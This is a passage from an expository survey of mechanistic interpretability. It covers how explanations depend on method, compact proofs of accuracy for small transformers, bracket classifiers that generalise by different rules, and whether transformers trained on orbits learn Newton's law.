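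Sun and Toneva used this test on their transformers with built-in sorting and counting procedures. They also tested GPT-2 and Pythia models, which use different circuits to complete the sentence about John, Mary and the drink. Scores averaged 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Pythia-2.8B counted as equivalent to Pythia-160M, which has about a seventeenth as many parameters. If this holds up, researchers could interpret the small model and apply the result to the large one. Two of the smaller Pythia models were unexpectedly close to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could only guess why.

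They also compared two tasks within GPT-2, predicting the next word or punctuation mark and naming a word's part of speech. The score was 0.48 overall and clearly higher for closing brackets and the marks that end a sentence, whose placement depends mostly on grammar. Researchers might therefore be able to break a complicated task into parts that resemble simpler tasks.

Congruity can suggest that two models share an interpretation, but it does not show what the interpretation is or how hard it would be to find. Researchers also have to know beforehand which parts of each model do not matter for the task.

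### What a comparison has to fix

Given these results, a claim that one model is more explainable than another has a definite meaning only if it specifies the method for finding explanations, the tolerance for accepting them and the level of description.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) shows how much an explanation depends on the method used to find it. Mahale studied one model, GPT-2 small, on the task with John and Mary, and varied seven choices an analyst has to make, such as how to ablate a part and how to score a circuit. All the settings came from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and whether it was mainly in the early, middle or late layers.

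Two randomly chosen statements differed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement described a large circuit in the early layers, and the next most common a small circuit in the late layers. Using the same scoring rule throughout reduced the disagreement to 59.4%. Even among circuits of the same size, statements about the layers alone differed in 27.1% of pairs. The behaviour of these circuits was almost uncorrelated, so they did not seem to be versions of one mechanism. Makou and colleagues had used a single search method, which may be why their circuits were more alike. Mahale's study covers only one model and one task, but it suggests that two analysts could report different mechanisms for identical models just because they chose different settings.

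A looser tolerance lets in more explanations. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked small language models questions such as who killed the father of *The Lion King*'s main character (Scar). Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 selected neurons with their values from a simpler question whose answer is Simba, and the models switched to that answer. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons, for this question and others like it.

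Two subsets with no neurons in common could each tip a model towards the wrong answer in 13 of the 15 cases where its confidence had been fairly low, but in only 4 of the 13 where it had been higher. Yavuz chose the dividing line between these groups after seeing some of the results, so it is somewhat arbitrary. Still, whether a set of neurons looks like the unique cause of an answer depends partly on how large a change the researcher requires.

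Sun and Toneva prove that if researchers may choose any level of description, every two models with the same outputs share an interpretation, because both fit the description "this input gives that answer". The counting network and the table network from the parity example are therefore equally explainable at the level of inputs and outputs, but not at the level of their middle units. One sentence describes all ten units of the counting network, while a description of the table network has to list which of its 1,024 units stand for strings with an odd number of ones.

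## Proof length as a measure of how much is understood

To compare how well people can explain two networks, researchers need to test every explanation the same way. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) propose a quantitative test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They turn an explanation into a mathematical proof that the network's accuracy is at least some value, then measure the proof's length and how close this guaranteed value, or bound, is to the true accuracy.

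Anyone can prove a network's accuracy without understanding it, by running it on every input and recording the results. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy, but it is very long. At the other extreme, an empty proof guarantees an accuracy of at least 0%, which is true of every network. A good explanation should allow a proof that is much shorter than brute force but still guarantees a high accuracy.

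The two parity networks from the first section show that proof length can differ between models that compute the same function. A brute-force proof takes 1,024 runs for either network. A shorter proof for the counting network starts by checking that the 100 weights between the bits and the middle units are all 1. The output then depends only on the number of ones, so 11 runs, one for each count from 0 to 10, cover every string. In the table network, each of the 1,024 strings has its own output weight, so a proof has to check every one.

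### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tried the idea on small transformers that take four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They trained 151 models from different seeds, each on less than 2.5% of the 16,777,216 possible sequences, and the average accuracy over all sequences was 99.92%. Each model has a single attention head and no other hidden layer. The head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to into the output scores. The weight grows about 3.4-fold each time a number goes up by one, so 50 gets about 140 times as much weight as 46.

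A smaller version of the task, with digits from 0 to 9, shows how a structured proof saves work. Checking every four-digit sequence by brute force would take 10,000 runs. In the sequence 3, 7, 5, 2, the largest digit is 7. The proof has to treat the last digit separately, because the attention weights depend on it and it also affects the output directly. For each wrong answer, the head computes a weighted average of contributions from the four digits. If order has no effect, the average for 3, 7, 5, 2 lies between the averages for 3, 7, 3, 2 and 5, 7, 5, 2. So a network that gets both of those sequences right also gets 3, 7, 5, 2 right.

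So the proof only has to check sequences made up of the largest digit, the last digit and one other digit repeated in the remaining places. There are 760 of these if the order of the first three digits doesn't matter. With numbers up to 63, there are 178,816, about 1% of all sequences. The actual proof also allows for the worst possible order, and it saves far more work by calculating shared matrix products once instead of for every sequence. Gross and colleagues call it cubic because the work grows with the cube of the number of possible inputs at each position.

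Their shorter, "subcubic" proofs rely on the account of how attention works. Numbers well below the largest get so little weight that a proof can treat all of them as if they were the most harmful one. In the network the researchers studied most closely, a gap of one to five below the largest number was usually enough. They counted sequences without a sufficient gap, about 6.9% of the total, as errors.

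In total they applied 102 proof strategies to every network. The table gives averages for four of them, with costs and dimensions (explained below) rounded to the nearest power of two:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 2¹⁴ |
| Subcubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ (2 million) | 2¹³ |
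| Subcubic, with attention simplified to one main pattern | 67.5% | 2²² (4 million) | 2¹² |

Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. The last proof would save work only in networks with many more possible inputs than these. The advantage over brute force grows quickly with the length of the list. For lists of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took, while the cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed 88.4% accuracy on average.

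Moving from brute force to the cubic proof cuts the computation required about four-million-fold, mainly by using how attention works in any one-layer network of this design. Using the account of how the trained networks favour larger numbers cuts it by only another factor of 16 and lowers the guarantee by 25 percentage points. Most of the reduction therefore does not come from understanding what these particular networks learned. A short proof shows that a network has usable structure, but some of that structure may come from the architecture rather than from training.

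### Counting what is left to look up

Gross and colleagues also used a measure called unexplained dimensionality to gauge how much understanding goes into a proof. It counts the separate values that someone still has to read off the network after accepting the proof's assumptions about its structure. The brute-force proof makes no such assumptions, so it requires 64 output scores for each of the 64⁴ sequences, or 64⁵ = 2³⁰ values in total. For the cubic proof, the researchers split the network into three 64 × 64 tables and two 64 × 4 tables, which contain 12,800 values, or 2¹⁴ to the nearest power of two.

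Proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions tended to be shorter, a correlation that Gross and colleagues call suggestive. Part of this correlation is automatic, because a proof has to compute every value that its assumptions leave open. The number of unexplained dimensions means little without the bound, because it does not show whether the assumptions are true. Anyone could assume that a network has a very simple structure, and the only consequence would be a poor bound.

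Across all the strategies, proofs that used more understanding tended to give looser bounds, because every simplification leaves out something the network does. The pattern reversed among proofs of the same kind, where the networks that best fitted the explanation tended to get the tightest bounds.

### Equally accurate networks with different guarantees

The 151 networks had almost the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. Their guarantees varied more, with standard deviations of 0.9 points for the cubic proof, 3.3 for the main subcubic proof and 6.2 for one of its variants.

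One cause of the differences in the bounds was how closely each network's attention followed the explanation. The attention scores form a table with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number the head can attend to. According to the explanation, every row should show the same steady rise. This pattern was on average 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern in the table, with a standard deviation of 130. For one kind of proof, differences in this ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in the bounds, and an increase of 130 in the ratio went with a bound about 2.6 points higher. All the networks seem to use the same mechanism, so the bounds differ at least partly because some networks carry it out more cleanly than others.

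Another problem for all the networks is that small unexplained errors add up in the proof, although they mostly cancel in the network. If 100 quantities are each off by 1 in a random direction, their sum is typically off by about 10, but someone who knows nothing about the directions has to allow for an error of 100.

The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. After Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from each matrix, the remainders looked like noise. In the network they studied most closely, these remainders changed the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85. By comparison, raising a number by one raises its score by about 7. By multiplying the four remainders together first, the researchers could prove that the change was no more than 10.7. Bounding each remainder separately gave a limit of 43, and a way of doing so that took less computation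 gave 2,732, about six times the difference between the scores of 0 and 63.

The noise was not completely random. When the researchers replaced the remainders with random numbers, the largest difference was typically 1.31, well below the actual value. They suspect that training allows larger errors for larger numbers, where the top two numbers in a sequence tend to be further apart.

Gross and colleagues also speculate that there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, a network with a simple mechanism could still have no short proof with a tight bound. They suggest estimating typical errors instead of worst-case ones. That would probably give more realistic figures, but the result would no longer be a guarantee.

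### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

The networks in that experiment lacked the part of a small transformer that is hardest to compress, the hidden layer of neurons after attention. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) examines such a layer in networks that use the pizza algorithm. Earlier researchers had run every input through the layer and confirmed that it doubles an angle, but they had not explained how.

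Yip and colleagues' answer is numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles. Each neuron has its own angle φ, which determines the inputs it responds to most, and it affects the output scores at an angle of 2φ. The neurons' angles are spread roughly evenly around the circle, so each neuron supplies one rectangle. With infinitely many neurons, the sum would become an exact integral. If θ is the sum of the two inputs' angles and C is the angle of a candidate answer, then

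∫ ReLU[cos(θ/2 + φ)] cos(C + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(θ − C)

where φ runs once around the circle. The right-hand side is highest when C equals θ, which is the correct answer.

Checking the layer this way takes much less computation. A matrix connecting the layer's 512 neurons to the network's 128 internal dimensions has 65,536 weights. Brute force goes through all of them for each of the 3,481 input pairs, which takes about 228 million steps. With the integral, the work scales with the number of weights plus the number of pairs, about 69,000. That is about 3,300 times fewer steps, ignoring constant factors, and the advantage grows with the number of inputs.

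The guarantee is weak, however. In the main network, the rectangles miss the true integral by only 3% to 5% of its typical size, but the proof guarantees only an error of at most 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. To get a bound that takes little computation, the researchers had to assume that the curve is as steep as possible everywhere. They also found no efficient way to account for the gaps and overlaps between neighbouring rectangles, which partly cancel. These figures apply to one step of the calculation, not to the whole network's accuracy.

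Looking inside the layer also explained why the clock formula accounted for 98% of the variation in the main network's scores and the pizza formula only 86%, although the network was thought to use the pizza method. Yip and colleagues traced the mismatch to a weaker signal at twice the main frequency in most neurons. This signal corresponds to the partner circles that help with opposite numbers.

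The researchers trained 151 networks in the same way, for long enough to get every sum right. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and its output, as the explanation requires. Another 27 had fewer than ten exceptions among their 512 neurons. The remaining 24 were just as accurate but fitted the explanation less well. They may use a different mechanism that is just as simple, or a messier version of the same one.

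### What a loose bound can mean

Proofs allow some comparisons that accuracy alone does not. Researchers can apply one set of proof strategies to many networks, as Gross and colleagues did, or use proofs to judge rival explanations of the same network. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) took the second approach in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They studied networks that learn to combine rearrangements of five objects, for which, as mentioned earlier, two research teams had given incompatible explanations. Wu and colleagues wrote programs that take a network and an explanation and compute a guaranteed accuracy. Because the programs do not assume that the explanation is correct, the guarantee holds even if the explanation is wrong, though a wrong explanation can lower the guaranteed accuracy.

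The earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee. With their own explanation, Wu and colleagues could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of their networks, in a third of the time brute force takes. This is good evidence for their explanation in those networks, but it doesn't show whether the explanation holds in the others.

A low bound is harder to interpret than a high one, because the fault may lie in the proof. Gross and colleagues raised the guarantee of one subcubic proof from 34.9% to 70.2% by improving the arithmetic, with about the same amount of computation and no change to the networks. Suppose two parts of a network both depend on the largest number, and whenever one adds 5 to a score, the other subtracts 5. Their effects cancel, but taking the worst case for each part separately gives −10. The researchers avoided much of this error by moving the average effect of one part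 into the other before looking for the worst case.

A fair comparison between two networks therefore needs proofs of similar quality for both. Using the same proof for both may still be unfair if the networks work differently. A proof written for the plain parity counter would fail on the disguised one, although someone who had decoded the disguised network could write an equally short proof for it. Proof length measures how much people have explained so far, which may be less than they could explain.

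Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, address a similar doubt by finding both a lower and an upper limit on the error. They study simpler stand-ins trained to imitate single layers of a language model, and ask how far a stand-in can depart from the real layer when someone rewords a sentence. A search for bad cases gives the lower limit on the worst-case error, and a formal proof gives the upper limit. In GPT-2, both limits rose in later layers, so the stand-ins do get worse there, and weak proofs alone don't explain the poor guarantees. The method does not yet scale to a whole model.

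Nobody has extended proofs of accuracy to whole language models either. Until recently, each kind of model and task needed a proof written by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that describes activations in many layers with one shared set of features. For a small language model that writes children's stories, the proof gave useful bounds within single layers of neurons, but the errors were too large for it to guarantee anything about the whole model.

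Much of the error arises when several features affect the same neuron. In an ordinary crosscoder, the largest feature accounts for about 30% of the combined size of the features' effects on a neuron. Training the crosscoder to avoid such overlaps raised this share to 60%, and it reproduced the activations almost as well. The language model did not change, so some of the overlap came from how the crosscoder described it.

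Ayonrinde and Jaburi think compact proofs are a promising way to judge explanations because they reward both accuracy and simplicity, but they describe scaling the method to much larger models as an open problem. Jaburi also worked on the group-operation proofs. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring explanations by their faithfulness and description length instead of by a proof about accuracy. Counting the parts in a circuit is simpler, and researchers already do this for language models.

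## Bracket classifiers with the same perfect score and different rules

A proof like those in the last section covers every input in a stated range, whereas two models can pass an ordinary test with different rules if the rules give the same answers on the inputs tested. Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, created this situation deliberately by training 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets true or false, using only strings on which two rules agree. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires the brackets to pair up properly, as they do in a correct formula.

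To check nesting, a person can read from left to right, adding one at each opening bracket and subtracting one at each closing bracket. This running total, called the depth, must never fall below zero and must end at zero. In `())(` the depths are 1, 0, −1 and 0. The string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but it fails the check because the third bracket has no open bracket left to close.

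| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | true | true | training and ordinary test |
| `((()` | false | false | training and ordinary test |
| `)(` | true | false | new strings only |
| `())(` | true | false | new strings only |

The researchers trained each model on 200,000 different strings, five times each, and all 270 models scored at least 99% on the ordinary test. Both counting brackets and checking their nesting fit the training data, and a model using either rule would get every ordinary test answer right, so even a longer test of the same kind could not show which rule a model had learned. The researchers then tested the models on 1,000 out-of-distribution strings, all with equal counts and improper nesting. They scored the answers by the nesting rule, so a model that only counts would get 0% and one that checks nesting would get 100%.

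### What the models did with new strings

Of the 270 models, 66 scored exactly 0%, so they applied the counting rule to every new string. Another 28 scored at least 90%, but only three of those followed the nesting rule on every one.

Eighteen models formed a surprising third group. They labelled a new string true if it began with an opening bracket and false if it didn't, and scored about 55%. They cannot have used this rule on familiar strings, because it would have mislabelled half of the false ones. Li and colleagues think the rule is left over from early training. All 18 models had one layer and were trained without weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the weights. One-layer models trained with weight decay always ended up counting.

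No one-layer model learned nesting. Two-layer models tended to learn it, and three-layer models varied the most. Weight decay pushed three-layer models towards counting but two-layer models towards nesting, so neither rule is simpler for every network. Changing only the starting weights, or only the order of the training data, could also move a model's score on the new strings by more than 90 percentage points.

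Models trained on ordinary language vary in a similar way. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test, but their scores ranged from 0% to 66% on one unfamiliar type of question, such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor".

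Models that disagree about `)(` match on accuracy but are not functionally equivalent, so they must differ internally. In this respect they are weaker evidence than the two skull networks, which produced the same picture in different ways. The bracket models do differ in how briefly a person can describe them. One sentence covers everything the 66 counting models did with the new strings, but Li and colleagues give no such summary for the many models that scored in the middle.

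### Looking for nesting in familiar strings

The main question was whether someone who had seen a model handle only familiar strings could predict from its internals how it would handle new ones. Li and colleagues looked at the attention heads, the units that set how much weight each earlier symbol gets. A bracket model gives its label at the end of the string, so they recorded how each head spread its attention over the brackets at that point.

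The string `())(((` has depths 1, 0, −1, 0, 1 and 2. It is false under both rules because it has four opening brackets and two closing ones. A model that only counts brackets can treat both closing brackets the same way, so a head that treats the second one differently, where the depth falls to −1, suggests that the model tracks nesting. The researchers called a head hierarchical if its attention cleanly separated negative depths from the rest in at least 80% of the strings that contained both.

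Nearly all these heads were of two kinds. A negative-depth detector attends most to brackets at negative depth, which here means the third one. A sign-matching head attends most to brackets whose depth has the same sign as the final depth (zero counts as positive), which here means all the others. Neither kind appeared in a model's first layer, probably because an earlier layer has to compute the depths. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues found this split between layers in two-layer transformers trained on a related bracket task (*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, 2023).

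Among the two- and three-layer models with a hierarchical head, 96% labeled most of the new strings by the nesting rule. But 32% of the models that followed the rule this often had no such head. They may have checked nesting in another way, since *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) showed that transformers can handle nested brackets with almost uniform attention.

Li and colleagues also compared the heads with other ways of identifying the models that follow the nesting rule. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is again no better than guessing.

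| Information used | Held-out models chosen at random | Held-out training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the held-out models had the same mix of training settings as the rest, the settings predicted a model's rule better than anything inside the model. When the researchers instead held out every model with a particular combination of depth and weight decay, the settings became almost useless for predicting the rule. The internal evidence also lost some of its predictive power, but kept much more of it than the settings did.

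The random forest in the second row received figures such as the largest attention weight and no information about depth, yet it did about as well as the hierarchical heads. This weakens the idea that the predictions succeeded because of interpretation. However, the forest had to learn from models whose behaviour was already known, while someone who found a depth-tracking head could have guessed what it meant without any such examples.

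### Removing the heads that predict the rule

A head can predict that a model follows the nesting rule without helping the model do so. Li and colleagues tested this by ablating the attention patterns, making every head attend equally to all earlier symbols. Models with negative-depth detectors then followed the rule less often, as expected if the detectors help carry it out. Models with sign-matching heads followed it more often, which suggests that these heads worked against the rule even though they predicted it as well as the detectors did.

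One possible reason is that every new string ends at depth zero, so a sign-matching head attends to all the brackets except the ones that break the nesting. Flat attention gives the brackets that break the nesting more weight. Li and colleagues suggest that the heads are either a side effect of learning the rule or a part that malfunctions on unfamiliar strings.

One limitation of this finding is that flattening all the attention at once also removes whatever the other heads were doing, although flattening one head at a time gave the same pattern with smaller effects. More importantly, the sign-matching heads worked against the nesting rule only when the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When they classified heads on familiar strings, as they had for the predictions, ablating either kind tended to make models follow the nesting rule less. The two classifications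 differ partly because a quarter of the heads that matched signs on familiar strings became negative-depth detectors on new ones.

Ablation often changed the score on new strings a great deal, but lowered accuracy on familiar ones by only 0.5% on average. A researcher who had tested only familiar strings might have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered. Li and colleagues suspect that the models have backup mechanisms that work well enough on familiar strings but fail on new ones. A simpler possibility is that the ablated models can still compare the numbers of opening and closing brackets, which is enough to classify every familiar string. If an opening bracket contributes +1 and a closing bracket −1, flat attention gives their average, which is zero exactly when the counts are equal.

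### A second test: turning statements into questions

Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 small language models that turn statements into questions. "The cat does chase the mice that do squeak" becomes "Does the cat chase the mice that do squeak?" A model can get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. The two rules give different questions for "The cat that doesn't sleep does purr". Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does the cat that doesn't sleep purr?", while moving the first one gives "Doesn't the cat that sleep does purr?"

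The training recipe came from *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024), which found that all its models scored 100% on familiar sentences, whichever rule they used on new ones. None of the 50 seeds learned the main-clause rule when the training data contained no sentences with a clause in the middle. With mixed data, some runs settled on one rule, some settled on the other, and some kept switching between the two.

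This time the sign was a head in the first three layers that, in at least 80% of familiar sentences, attended to the main clause's auxiliary just before the question began. Of the 79 models, 59 had one. Going by the reported precision and recall, about 45 of those 59 mostly followed the main-clause rule on new sentences, compared with about 8 of the other 20. Guessing each model's rule from the sign would be right for 72% of the models, only slightly more than the 67% from guessing "main clause" every time.

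It is also less obvious why this head should indicate the main-clause rule, because the main clause's auxiliary is always the first one in the familiar sentences. A head that just finds the first auxiliary would qualify too.

Although these heads helped to predict which rule a model followed, ablating them changed the average score on new sentences by less than one percentage point, and all 59 models still got every familiar sentence right. The heads may be by-products of the mechanism that applies the rule, or each may be one of several parts that do the same job.

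Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, found that models of this type can contain both rules at once. They took a partly trained model that followed the main-clause rule on 30% of new sentences and switched off selected attention heads without changing any weights. Switching off one set left a smaller network that always followed the main-clause rule, and switching off another left one that never did but still handled familiar sentences perfectly. The same procedure failed on untrained networks, so it was probably not creating the rules itself. They could still find both smaller networks late in training, when the full model mostly followed the main-clause rule. There may therefore be no simple answer to which rule such a model has learned.

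### Prediction and intervention as tests of understanding

Li and colleagues argue that researchers should judge an interpretation by whether it predicts what a model will do with unseen inputs. They call this view instrumentalist, after the position in philosophy of science that theories are tools for prediction and need not describe real objects. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use their no-miracles argument to defend the opposing view, realism.

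Friedman and colleagues replaced part of their bracket models with simplified versions, as researchers often do to make a network readable. A version that kept only four dimensions of the information that determines attention gave almost the same answers as the original on familiar bracket structures, but clearly different ones on new structures. An explanation can therefore match a model's behaviour on one kind of data and fail to match it on another. *Position* (2026) recommends testing explanations on data that preserve the proposed mechanism but break competing shortcuts.

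Successful prediction doesn't prove that anyone understands the mechanism. Depth, width and weight decay predicted the models' bracket rules with an AUC of 0.95, but they don't explain how a model checks brackets. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a language model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

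Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) combined the two kinds of test in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, and their results favour parts that a model actually uses. They studied Llama-3-8B on several tasks, including the sentence about John, Mary and the drink. To answer correctly, the model has to register whether the repeated name came first or second. The researchers copied the activations that carry this information from an unfamiliar sentence into familiar ones that the model had got right. If the model then gave the name that the copied position called for, they predicted that it had answered the unfamiliar sentence correctly. With names from another language, this method had an AUC of 0.997, compared with 0.767 for the model's own confidence, and it was the best method in eight of ten unfamiliar settings.

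Even here, some activations that strongly affected the answer were poor predictors of whether it was right, perhaps because the model computes them just as well when it makes a mistake. Prediction and intervention therefore test different claims. Any reliable sign is enough to predict what a model will do, even one the model doesn't use, but anyone who claims to have found the mechanism also has to intervene, preferably on inputs where the candidate rules disagree.

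Li and colleagues knew the two main candidate rules in advance in both of their settings. They noticed the first-bracket rule only because they looked at the models' answers to new strings, a step that predicting from familiar data is supposed to make unnecessary. The bracket models were also tiny, with at most 153,000 parameters. Training hundreds of copies of a large language model to look for such signs would be very expensive.

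*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which entrants attempt something similar with much larger models. They judge from a model's internals whether it would still solve an olympiad problem after changes such as different numbers. On an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe was right 58% of the time (margin of error about 8 points), and a classifier based on the model's confidence while reasoning was right 69% of the time (margin about 10 points). Guessing would be right half the time, so the probe may have done no better than chance.

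## Planetary orbits: accurate prediction with and without forces inside

The counting and nesting rules for brackets disagree about strings such as `)(`, so new strings could show which rule a model had learned. Two methods of predicting a planet's path can agree about every future position. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves around an ellipse with the sun at one focus, faster when it is nearer the sun. Someone who has recorded enough positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue along the curve. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that pulls the planet towards the sun:

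F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

Newton's method can predict a planet's next position from its last two if the star's pull is known. Suppose a planet circles a star at distance 1, in units where gravity at that distance causes an acceleration of 1, and an astronomer records its position every 0.2 units of time. It was at (0.98, −0.20) and is now at (1, 0). Without gravity it would repeat its last step and arrive at (1.02, 0.20). Gravity pulls it toward the star by the acceleration times the square of the time step, which is 0.04, so it arrives at (0.98, 0.20). Continuing along the circle gives the same answer. If a passing star pulls the planet off the circle, continuing along it no longer gives the right position, but Newton's law still applies.

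### A transformer that predicts orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer trained only to predict orbits also learns Newton's mechanics. They simulated 10 million solar systems, turned the positions of the planets and their stars into 20 billion tokens (the units a transformer reads and predicts), and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on them. On solar systems that were not in the training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation (R² above 0.9999). A hundred steps ahead, its mean squared error was still roughly 1,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is.

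Their test is called an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalise in one way rather than another when the data allow both. The probe fine-tunes the network, which means training it further on a new task, and examines how it generalises from a few examples. An ordinary probe, by contrast, reads the network's activations.

The procedure is easiest to follow when there are only a few possible states. One of the test problems has a walker on a line of five positions, starting at position 1. The input is a list of moves: left, right or stay. "Right, right, left" and "stay, right" both end at position 2, so they lead to the same state. The probe then works like this:

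1. Give each of the five positions a random value, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 lists of moves, each labelled with the value of its final position.
3. Record the copy's answers for other lists.
4. Go back to the original network and repeat with new random values, 100 times in all.

Two scores summarise the answers. R-IB (R for "respecting" state) measures how consistently the network gives the same answer to lists that end at the same position. D-IB measures how well its answers distinguish lists that end at different positions. Vafa and colleagues scale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They need both because a network that gave every list the same answer would do perfectly on R-IB and fail on D-IB.

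Orbits have infinitely many possible states, each made up of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers made 100 small tasks in which the answer was a simple function of the state, and compared the transformer with a reference model that received the true state. If the transformer also generalised from the state, it would give similar answers for two orbits whenever the reference model did. But it often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

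### Five formulas for gravity

Vafa and colleagues also tested whether the transformer could predict the force itself. They fine-tuned it on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems and used symbolic regression to find a short formula for its predictions in terms of m₁, m₂ and r. Five samples of 1,000 predictions gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and another was sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five did not include the distance r.

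A reference model that received the true masses and positions did much better, although it only looked up the two most similar known cases. Symbolic regression on its predictions recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the procedure can find the law when the predictions follow it.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from one fine-tuned network, which computes one function. Probably no short formula fits that function, and the search returned a different poor fit each time.

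The comparison with the reference model is also a little unfair to the transformer. A light planet follows the same path around its star whatever its mass, so positions alone are not enough to determine m₁. The researchers solved much of this problem by giving the transformer two true forces from every test orbit, which left only the distance to vary. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies visibly move. This produced the formula m₁/eʳ, which is simpler but still wrong.

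They also tested five types of network on the line of positions and the board game Othello, and found a similar gap between prediction and generalisation. The networks' top prediction was always a legal move on the line and at least 99% of the time in Othello. On the five-position line, the transformer scored 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB, while an LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92. In Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62. All five types tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves, which is understandable, since predicting legal moves does not require telling those boards apart.

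The Othello results are also a reason to be cautious about the scores. An untrained transformer scored higher than the trained one, with 0.71 and 0.84. Yet when the researchers fine-tuned both to judge which player had more pieces on the board, the trained one was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%. Training on moves had clearly helped with a new question about the board, but the two scores did not reflect this.

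### Bins, noise and a short context

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the transformer's failure to learn the law of gravity to three choices Vafa and colleagues made in setting up the model.

The first is tokenisation. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate, from −50 to 50 times the Earth's distance from the sun, into 7,000 bins and made every bin a separate token. Each token starts training with a random embedding, so the embeddings of neighbouring bins, such as 3,500 and 3,501, are initially no more related than those of any other two. Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to try to recover each bin's location from its embedding in the published network. The R² was only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds.

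They studied the problem further on simple waves in one dimension. With V bins and D training tokens, the shortfall followed the formula

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Liu and colleagues call the poor map a "deal breaker", because computing a force that depends on distance requires the distance. That seems too strong, since a network that predicts positions with an R² above 0.9999 almost certainly still represents where the planets are. It may recover their locations in later layers, or store them in a form that a linear probe misses, a possibility Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

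Liu and colleagues prefer to drop the bins and give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. But when the network forecasts a long path this way, each prediction becomes an input to the next, and small errors grow until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off. Bins limit this growth by forcing every prediction back onto a fixed set of values. Liu and colleagues instead limit it with a method called noisy contexts. During training, they add random errors to the past positions but keep the true next position as the target, so the network learns to correct small mistakes. With a well-chosen amount of noise, networks that used plain coordinates beat those that used bins at every size of training set. Without noise, they could do worse than bins when there was plenty of data, which may be why Vafa and colleagues found that bins worked better.

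Even then, Newton's law did not appear until Liu and colleagues changed the context length, the number of past positions available to the network. Vafa and colleagues had used sequences of 1,000 observations. Liu and colleagues compared context lengths of 100 and two, and used linear probes to look for two sets of quantities. The first set was the strength of the force and its horizontal and vertical components. The second described the ellipse by half the length of each axis and a vector that points to the planet's closest approach and grows as the ellipse becomes more stretched. The table gives the R² from the best layer.

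| Past positions available | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues call the short-context network Newtonian and the long-context one Keplerian. At context lengths in between, the scores shifted steadily from one pattern to the other.

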